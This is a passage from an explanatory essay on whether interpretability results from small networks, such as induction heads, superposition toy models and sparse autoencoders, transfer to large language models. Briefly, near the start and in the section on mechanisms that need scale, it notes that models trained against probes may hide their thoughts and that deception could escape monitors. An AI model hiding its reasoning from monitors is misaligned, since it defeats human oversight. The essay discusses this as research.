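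Acting on a conclusion can also make it false. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed a second rice harvest each year. Poor villagers gained at first, but landowners now had to harvest quickly and began renting machines instead of hiring the villagers. A developer who changes a model's architecture, or trains it to avoid triggering a probe, similarly changes the system an earlier explanation described. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano expected that training a model not to appear to have certain thoughts would lead it to hide them. He still thought interpretability would be very useful as a warning.

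### Confirming a theory on a substitute

Physicists face an extreme version of this problem with black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit heat-like radiation, which current experiments are far from able to detect. In 1981 William Unruh showed that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form. Where the fluid flows inward faster than sound, sound cannot escape, so the fluid forms a "dumb hole" that should emit its own version of the radiation. Laboratories have since built several kinds of dumb hole. The question is whether seeing the radiation in them is a reason to believe that black holes emit it too.

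*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) answers with Bayesian probability, which represents degrees of belief as numbers and updates them on evidence. Let M be the claim that the standard model describes black holes adequately, A the corresponding claim about the fluid, and E the observation of radiation in the fluid. The paper first shows that the matching equations are not enough for the experiment to confirm anything about black holes, because if the assumptions behind M and A are independent, then P(M | E) = P(M).

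A shared assumption, X, can connect the two. Both derivations involve wavelengths so short that the theories behind them should no longer apply, and X is the claim that physics at this scale does not significantly affect the radiation. Theoretical work by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gives some reason to believe X. Dardashti and colleagues prove that P(M | E) > P(M) under four conditions:

- 0 < P(X) < 1
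- P(M | X) > P(M | not X)
- P(A | X) > P(A | not X)
- P(E | A) > P(E | not A)

The laboratory result raises the probability of A, which raises the probability of X, which in turn raises the probability of M. For neural networks, X might be the claim that the same task and training method produce the same mechanism in networks of any size. Without some reason to believe X, even a perfect explanation of a small transformer is no evidence about a large one.

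Results from more kinds of fluid help less and less. As their number grows, the total increase in the probability of M approaches

P(not X) · [P(M | X) − P(M | not X)].

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that P(X) is 0.5 and the large model uses a certain mechanism with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability that the large model uses the mechanism is then 0.5. Agreement among any number of small networks could raise it to at most 0.8, its value if X were certain. Researchers would need evidence from large models to raise it further. Dardashti and colleagues also prove that physicists learn less from an experiment when they are already confident about the physics of the fluid. By the same reasoning, researchers would learn less from another small transformer of a familiar type than from a design whose mechanism is hard to predict.

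Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, accept the theorem but deny that it shows confirmation in any interesting sense. The result depends heavily on the initial probabilities, especially on the difference between P(M | X) and P(M | not X), and there is no conclusive argument that this difference is positive. They think scientists normally treat such a result as a reason to investigate further. With Karen Crowther, they had already argued in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2019) that these experiments rely on the assumption that the theory of black holes is adequate, which is the point in question. Linnemann and Wüthrich now add that initial probabilities taken from speculative theory deserve little trust, while if they come from a well-tested theory of black holes, the fluid is no longer needed.

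The dilemma is less severe for neural networks, because researchers can examine the internals of a large model. They can check how often mechanisms carry over in models they have access to and use that rate as the initial probability for the next model. Linnemann and Wüthrich describe a similar practice among physicists who study gravitational waves. Early analyses of a black-hole merger called GW170729 started from default assumptions and ruled out a net spin of zero. When researchers based the initial probabilities on a catalogue of mergers instead, they could no longer rule out zero. A catalogue of attempted transfers between neural networks would have to include the failures, or researchers would overestimate the rate.

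### A calculation with illustrative numbers

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on whether the networks share mechanisms. Suppose a researcher initially gives a 0.3 probability to the claim that a certain mechanism dominates in a large model, meaning that it does most of the work on a task. The researcher then finds it in a small network. If the two networks share mechanisms for this task, the finding raises the probability to 0.95. If they do not, it stays at 0.3. With s as the chance that they share mechanisms, the new probability is

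0.95s + 0.3(1 − s).

For s = 0.5, this is 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625. For s = 0.2, it is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43. Given the same result on the small network, a researcher who assumes s = 0.5 would therefore think the mechanism probably dominates in the large model, while one who assumes s = 0.2 would think it probably does not. A value of 0.9 would require s to be about 0.92.

Studying the small network more thoroughly would hardly help. If s is 0.5, raising the 0.95 to 1 increases the answer only from 0.625 to 0.65. Evidence that instead raised s to 0.8 would increase the answer to 0.82.

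The researcher can also test the large model directly. Suppose a weak test and a strong test both succeed 90% of the time if the mechanism dominates. If it does not, the weak test succeeds 30% of the time and the strong test 3%. The table shows the probability that the mechanism dominates after each test succeeds.

| Evidence from the small network | Before a direct test | After a weak test | After a strong test |
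|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Finding, with s = 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Finding, with s = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

In this numerical example of Khosrowi's bind, evidence from the small network makes a large difference when the direct test on the large model is weak and very little when it is strong. Current tests on large models are often closer to weak, because several explanations can predict the same result, so small networks still have some value as evidence. They could lose most of that value as the tests improve, although work on small networks might lead to those improvements.

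### Convenient tasks and mechanisms that need scale

Researchers chose modular addition because they could list every input, each answer was either right or wrong, and they could keep training until the network generalised perfectly, not because it resembles what language models usually do. These conditions probably favour a clean algorithm. Ordinary text seldom has a single correct next word, and a model can do well by combining many unreliable clues. The small networks that researchers understand best may therefore have tidier mechanisms than is usual.

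The choice of components can introduce a similar bias. Christiano suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest circuits to explain, and that replacing a single randomly chosen neuron in an image model might be much harder. Picking neurons at random would be a fairer test of how widely the methods work. Researchers could likewise choose small tasks by sampling from what large models do. Complete explanations would then be rarer, but they would be better evidence about large models.

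Smaller networks lack some mechanisms altogether, such as the one Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, so choosing different tasks would not help researchers find them there. This is a particular problem for monitoring, because some of the abilities that worry developers most, such as sustained deception, may require a capable model. A small network might still contain some of the parts. For example, two-layer networks have induction heads like those in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, but researchers could not have learned from those networks how the parts of the whole circuit work together.

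Neuroscientists disagree about toy models for similar reasons. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter, defends models with just a few neurons. Many laboratory tasks reduce an animal's behaviour to a choice between two levers or a response to a flash, and networks of one to four neurons can solve many of them. The essay contrasts these small networks with Centaur, which models human behaviour in such experiments using over 70 billion parameters. By a rough count of connections, it is about ten million times larger than a roundworm's nervous system. Researchers do not know how Centaur works. The essay concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects in deep visual networks.

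The best argument for generalizing from small networks to large ones concerns methods. Researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a wrong picture of how a network works. They developed a method that silences combinations of elements and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. A method that fails on a small network whose workings are known will probably have the same problem on a larger one. Success on a small network is weaker evidence, because the larger network may pose difficulties that the small one lacks. The neuroscientists' case for small tasks is harder to carry over to AI, since developers have to monitor whatever a model does for its users and cannot limit it to a simple task like choosing between two levers.

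### The valley of confused abstractions

Inferring from small networks to large ones is harder because interpretability may both fall and rise as networks grow more capable. In a talk around 2017, Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, showed a graph in which very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat stronger ones are hard, and still stronger ones become easier again as their concepts get closer to human ones. He called the dip in interpretability the valley of confused abstractions. Past some level of ability, models might become harder to understand again.

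Olah gave his evidence in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the graph. He wrote that a model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard to understand if it has one. Large convolutional networks, which are designed for images, are perhaps slightly easier than the model with one hidden layer. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah stressed that these were informal impressions and that people should not take the graph too seriously.

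He offered several explanations and suspected a combination of them. Weak models may be unable to represent the right concepts and use a confusing mixture of rough rules instead. Small datasets may lead models to memorise odd details. Stronger models may also store fewer features in overlapping directions, or the pattern may be peculiar to image models. If the first explanation is right, some mechanisms in small networks are makeshift solutions that larger networks replace, and looking for them in a large model would be a mistake.

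Nanda doubted that the valley exists for language models. Tiny transformers had turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, unlike tiny image models, and the modular-addition network was very clean. He guessed that separate symbols such as words and numbers lend themselves to tidy algorithms, while an image model needs many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Christiano was also "intuitively a bit skeptical", though he acknowledged that Olah had far more practical experience. He expected smaller models to be easier in general, but thought projects on the very simplest ones might do little more than clarify what "understanding" means.

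A commenter on the post suggested that both sides could be right if they were measuring different things. Researchers may understand nearly all of the few things a tiny transformer does. In a larger model, they may understand more abilities but a smaller share of the total. This would fit the results so far on language models, where researchers can explain many individual behaviours but no whole model. The valley also weakens the neuroscientists' argument about methods. Looking for neurons that match human concepts fails on a digit classifier with one hidden layer but works much better on InceptionV1, so a method that fails on a small network may still work on a larger one.

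### Christiano on working without regard to scale

Christiano's 2021 comments contain the clearest defence of detailed work that does not scale. In his view, the main obstacle was that researchers almost never understood any part of a network well. They did not yet have good methods that were merely too slow for large models. He gave three reasons for not worrying much about scale:

- In the worst case, developers could probably automate the steps a person takes to understand a network, cheaply enough to apply them to the largest models.
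- Each detailed explanation teaches researchers more about how to do the work and how networks are organised. Once they can do it well, they may also see how to write an algorithm that scales.
- Computing power is unlikely to be the main limit. If it were, interpretability would be one of the easier parts of machine learning, and he would expect very rapid progress.

The first reason holds only if the human steps lead to correct explanations. If they do not, automating them would produce more mistakes. The second reason is the most important for small networks because it depends on their value mainly as a way to develop methods, which does not require a large model to contain the same circuits.

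Christiano was defending the study of tiny pieces of networks, which differs slightly from the study of tiny networks. He was somewhat more excited about applying this approach to large language models than to the image models that researchers had mostly used until then, because he thought language models were more likely to resemble the systems that matter in the long run. A researcher who explains one small part of a large model doesn't need the second and third premises, since there is no second network to compare. The researcher still needs the fourth and fifth, because the rest of the model is unexplained.

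Christiano also said he would change his mind and suggest concentrating on scale if researchers had explained many small circuits without the work getting easier or teaching them anything general. In 2021 he thought the field had too few examples to judge, but it now has many more. Attribution graphs have automated part of the search for circuits, and researchers have learned some general lessons, such as looking for features in directions rather than single neurons. Complete explanations have not become easier, since ARC's researchers still cannot account for the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters. Christiano's condition therefore seems closer to being met for complete explanations than for fragments.

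## Learning from the prompt: a small-model explanation tested in larger models

Researchers have followed the induction head further from small networks into large ones than any other component. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer, attention-only transformers, and in 2022 many of the same researchers proposed that induction heads also account for most of the learning from prompts in large models. Other groups have since tested that proposal on models with billions of parameters.

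### How an induction head works

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The two heads then work in three steps:

1. The previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds a record that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares its query with the keys at earlier positions. The query represents the current token, and the keys represent the predecessors that the previous-token head recorded. The match is at "sat", so the induction head attends there.
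3. The induction head copies what it finds to the output, which raises the score of "sat".

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", so the two heads can repeat a whole passage. The rule does not depend on what the tokens are. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of n tokens twice and calculating

induction score = (1/n) · Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ, rᵢ₊₁)

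where r′ᵢ is the i-th token of the second copy, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that followed its first occurrence, and A is the share of attention that one gives to the other. Because the sequence is random, a head cannot score well by relying on word pairs from its training data.

A high score shows where a head attends on repeated text but not how it finds that position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which attends to the next position.

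Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's appearance.

### The case for large models

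In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They thought that in large models, besides copying literally, these heads might also match tokens by similarity and so continue a pattern by analogy.

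"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws its evidence from 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It makes six arguments and grades each one. The table shows the grades for the claim that induction heads do most of the in-context learning.

| Argument | Small attention-only networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
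| 2. A change to the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Disabling the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No grade |
| 4. Some of the same heads do more abstract tasks | No grade | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism itself should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | No grade |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | No grade | Analogy |

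The first argument is based on an abrupt change early in training, which occurred in every model with more than one layer. Before the change, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 lower than at token 50. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, which corresponds to giving the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and they would cause two changes seen on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys", and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

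For the second argument, Olsson and colleagues let each attention head mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

new key(j) = σ(α) · key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · key(j−1)

Training sets α, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. The mixing does what a previous-token head does, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement for the first time, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

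The strongest evidence came from disabling heads in small attention-only networks, where almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their full-scale models. Their evidence for those models included a few examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended to the corresponding words while the model processed the same sentence in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also passed the test on random sequences. The examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they cover too few tasks to show how much of the model's in-context learning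 depends on these heads.

The sixth argument explicitly extends the explanation from small models to large ones. All the models with more than one layer went through the same change, improved by about the same amount at learning from the prompt, and formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues asked where the mechanism would have changed if it were different in large models, and why none of the measurements showed it. The rival explanation they found most compelling was that large models have more heads, and so more room for other circuits that combine heads from different layers. If all such circuits form during the same period, those that do not perform induction could account for most of the learning from the prompt above a certain model size, and the graphs would look much the same.

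One of the similarities was also weaker than it looked. Loss fell by about 0.4 in both a two-layer network and a model with 13 billion parameters. But large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so their loss is already lower by token 50. Reducing it by another 0.4 is probably harder, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that additional mechanisms might be responsible.

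### Function-vector heads

A plausible candidate for such a mechanism appeared soon afterwards. In a few-shot prompt, a user gives a model several examples of a task and then a new case, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The answer, "dirty", is not in the prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it. Eric Todd and colleagues found that the outputs of certain attention heads encode the task, in this case finding opposites. The sum of those outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model do the task without any examples.

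Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

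The two kinds of head were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. However, the scores were correlated. In most of the models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

That correlation can make ablation results misleading, because a researcher who disables the strongest induction heads also disables some heads that matter for another reason. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads selected by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when disabling induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when disabling function-vector heads.

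In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads under this rule reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened as models grew. Testing only the smallest model would not have revealed this difference.

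Because of the exclusion rule, the experiment can't show what induction contributes in heads that are strong at both. Other heads may also have compensated for the disabled ones, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. Neither problem easily explains such a lopsided result, because the same rule and the same risk of compensation applied to the function-vector heads.

### Two measures of one ability

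These results do not simply refute the 2022 hypothesis, because Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each, whereas Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between two positions in ordinary text. When Yin and Steinhardt also calculated this loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with scale. In their smallest models, neither kind mattered much more than random heads, which fits poorly with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small networks.

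Ordinary text is very repetitive, which helps to explain why the two measures disagree. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with no training signal from those tokens. Its token-loss difference got worse during training, while that of an ordinary model suddenly improved. On positions where copying could not give the answer, the two models showed no significant difference. Olsson and colleagues' measure therefore seems to track mostly copying.

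Olsson and colleagues chose their measure of in-context learning because it was more general than any set of tasks, and acknowledged that it does not isolate particular behaviours. But the choice affects what a developer should do to stop a model from picking up a harmful task from examples in a prompt. Disabling the induction heads would probably make the model worse at repeating text but leave most of its ability to learn the task intact.

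Even copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, disabling the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while disabling the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16.

### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell. No head changed in the opposite direction.

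They offered two conjectures. The first is that learning induction may make the more complex mechanism easier to learn. The second is that function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention is spread over more tasks. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which function-vector heads with fairly low induction scores still mattered a lot. To test the first, they suggested removing induction heads during training.

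The experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close to that test. Their model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever reached an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and it did not show the abrupt change early in training. It could still learn from examples. The table gives average accuracy on 34 tasks that cannot be solved by copying from the prompt.

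| Few-shot prompts | Ordinary model | Model with copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In some of the standard prompts, the right answer happened to appear as the answer to another example, and the ordinary model apparently benefited from copying it. Function-vector heads still formed in the other model and still mattered for its accuracy. When the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random as a control, copying developed almost normally.

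Strong induction heads therefore do not seem to be a necessary stage, but weak ones might be, because the training method reduced induction without eliminating it. The main result comes from a single training run, though two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Both models had low accuracy on many of the tasks.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the 2022 hypothesis. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they identified the training samples that contributed most to forming induction heads. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Removing the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the data, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up. In-context learning strengthened and weakened along with the heads, which Chen and colleagues regard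 as direct causal evidence that in-context learning depends on them.

However, their intervention changed the data rather than the heads, so repetitive text might improve both separately. The models were also small, and induction heads could well matter for in-context learning at 70 million parameters, as Yin and Steinhardt also found, but much less for few-shot tasks at 7 billion.

### Copying tokens, words and rules

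The looser part of the 2022 hypothesis, that large models perform induction on things more abstract than tokens, has held up better. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found two largely separate groups of copying heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy whole words. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", a word of three tokens, its token heads attend to the first token, "window", and its concept heads attend to the last, "ane".

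Disabling the concept heads made the models worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. With 32 token heads disabled, the models could no longer copy nonsense but could still convey meaning. For example, when asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama 3 8B wrote an equivalent one-line expression instead. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues had stressed that a single head could both copy random tokens and translate. Such heads exist, but they do not seem typical in these larger models.

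Concept heads also differ from function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took activations from a prompt for translating a word from one language to another and inserted them into a prompt with a different word and different languages. Activations from concept heads changed which word the model translated, while those from function-vector heads changed the language it translated into.

Induction can also work on rules. In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues described a three-stage circuit for prompts made of arbitrary words in a fixed pattern, such as "lamp river lamp". Some heads convert the words into variables (A, B, A), "symbolic induction" heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads find the word that fits. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested how function vectors relate to this circuit in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma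 2. With no examples, the model followed the A-B-A rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86%. With the vector added, the rate was still 65% when the symbolic induction heads were disabled, but only 13% when the retrieval heads were disabled.

The function vector thus largely replaces the output of the symbolic induction stage. If that is true of few-shot learning more widely, then the successor to the induction head also performs a kind of induction. However, the task is very simple, and its answers are always words from the prompt. As with the indirect-object circuit, researchers could not have discovered these stages by studying two-layer networks.

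The function-vector account also has gaps. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions in four models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found the vectors almost perpendicular, meaning they had almost nothing in common. In one example, they steered Llama 3.1 70B towards giving the opposite of "salty". A vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

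A different set of heads represented the concepts more consistently. Vectors from those heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of the format they came from, but they generally steered the model less strongly. Those heads were also not the ones that drove the model's few-shot answers. A monitor that recognised a task by its function vector could therefore miss the same task in another format.

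### What stayed the same at larger sizes

Researchers can recognise induction heads in large models with the same test as in small ones. They can also predict when the heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to appear:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

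B is the number of passages the model processes before each parameter update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens with 16 passages and about 410 million with 512. Model size made no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values.

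Small networks were a poor guide to how much of the in-context learning these heads do. That share also depends on more than model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer. Another applied a block of layers twice in each forward pass. The third started training with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers.

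In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt found. But the looped and grown models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did for both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The small network was a good guide to those heads because the large model had inherited them, whereas an ordinary large model develops its own from random weights.

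## Storing many concepts in few neurons: from a toy model to large models

An induction head is a single component of a model, but most features have no component to themselves. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars, so an observer learns little from seeing it active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very small network to study why unrelated features share neurons. Encouraged by their answer, researchers developed sparse autoencoders and have since applied them to models in public use.

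### The toy model

The network receives a list of n numbers, each of which represents how strongly one feature is present. It squeezes them into a shorter list of m numbers and then tries to restore the originals:

h = W·x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of offsets. The inputs are artificial. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

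L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has nothing to do except remember its input. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse inputs because they believed that real features are sparse. Very few sentences mention any particular bridge, for instance.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest interesting case, the network has to store two features in one number. It could keep the first and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. Or it could store them in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂.

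Suppose the network stores both features and only the first is present, with a value of 0.8. Then h is 0.8, and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. Without ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. But if the features are 0.8 and 0.6, h is 0.2. The outputs are then 0.2 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.6.

Storing both therefore works best when the features seldom occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and let both features have an importance of 1. If a network drops the second feature, its best constant output for that feature is the average, p/2, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores both, with offsets of zero, makes errors only when both are present, which has probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that value averages 1/6, so the expected loss across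 the two outputs is p²/3.

| Chance that each feature is present | Loss from dropping one | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing both features is better when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). Better offsets would raise that threshold somewhat. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16, because the errors also damage the more important feature.

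Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of feature sparsities and importances. They found that a small change in either could switch the network from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition, or to giving it the whole dimension.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Larger versions stored more features as the inputs became sparser. To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

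Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes. Three features that share two dimensions form a triangle and score 2/3 each, while five form a pentagon and score 2/5.

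The networks also tended to use perpendicular directions, which do not interfere with each other, for features that often occur together, and overlapping directions for features that never do.

Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their set-up, in which the features were mostly independent and equally common. They said it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks. The broader claim that sparse features make superposition worthwhile depends much less on those assumptions than the pentagons do.

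### Superposition and scaling laws

Three years later, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used a version of the toy model to explain scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. There had been no agreed explanation for this pattern. The researchers varied the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. With a lot of superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for many different frequency distributions.

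This happens because the squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference. The researchers found the same relationship between width and loss in several families of open language models, whose output vectors also overlapped as predicted. This is some of the best quantitative evidence that the toy model describes large ones. However, the researchers used tokens as stand-ins for features, so it is weaker evidence about how models store abstract concepts. Researchers also cannot determine from a scaling law which concepts a model stores or where.

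### Sparse autoencoders

One response to superposition is to build networks without it. Anthropic's researchers tried this before they turned to sparse autoencoders, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains. They let so few neurons be active that superposition was impossible, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

The cause was the loss function. Suppose four equally likely situations, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Logarithmic loss, which is used to train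 language models, therefore favors the neuron that responds to two situations. The toy model used squared error, which does not always favor such neurons, so this part of its findings did not carry over to language models.

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and separate the features afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel study, looks for a set of directions that can rebuild each activation using only a few of them at a time. This approach makes sense if superposition requires sparse features.

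A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that does this. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations x at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite them. Its first half calculates how active each feature is, and its second half adds up the corresponding directions:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here wᵢ detects feature i, cᵢ and b are offsets, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The list of directions is called the dictionary, and it is usually much longer than x. In the version that Anthropic used in 2024, training minimises the average of

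‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for each token. A larger λ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features. Bricken and colleagues had no satisfactory single measure of that, and relied partly on checking their method on toy models with known features, which they called crucial to their early progress.

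### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron matched this feature, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This fits the toy model's prediction that features overlap when they seldom occur together. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a very similar Arabic feature.

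The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

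Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Increasing the feature's activation made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code, and decreasing it made Sonnet respond to faulty code with the output the code would have produced if it were correct. The researchers had interpreted these features from the text that activated them, so the interventions tested the interpretations separately. They chose these features as clear examples, but randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

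The method and the idea that many features correspond to directions therefore both carried over to a far larger model. Nobody could have found the code-error feature in the one-layer transformer, whose features reflected a much shallower knowledge of text.

### What the dictionaries leave out

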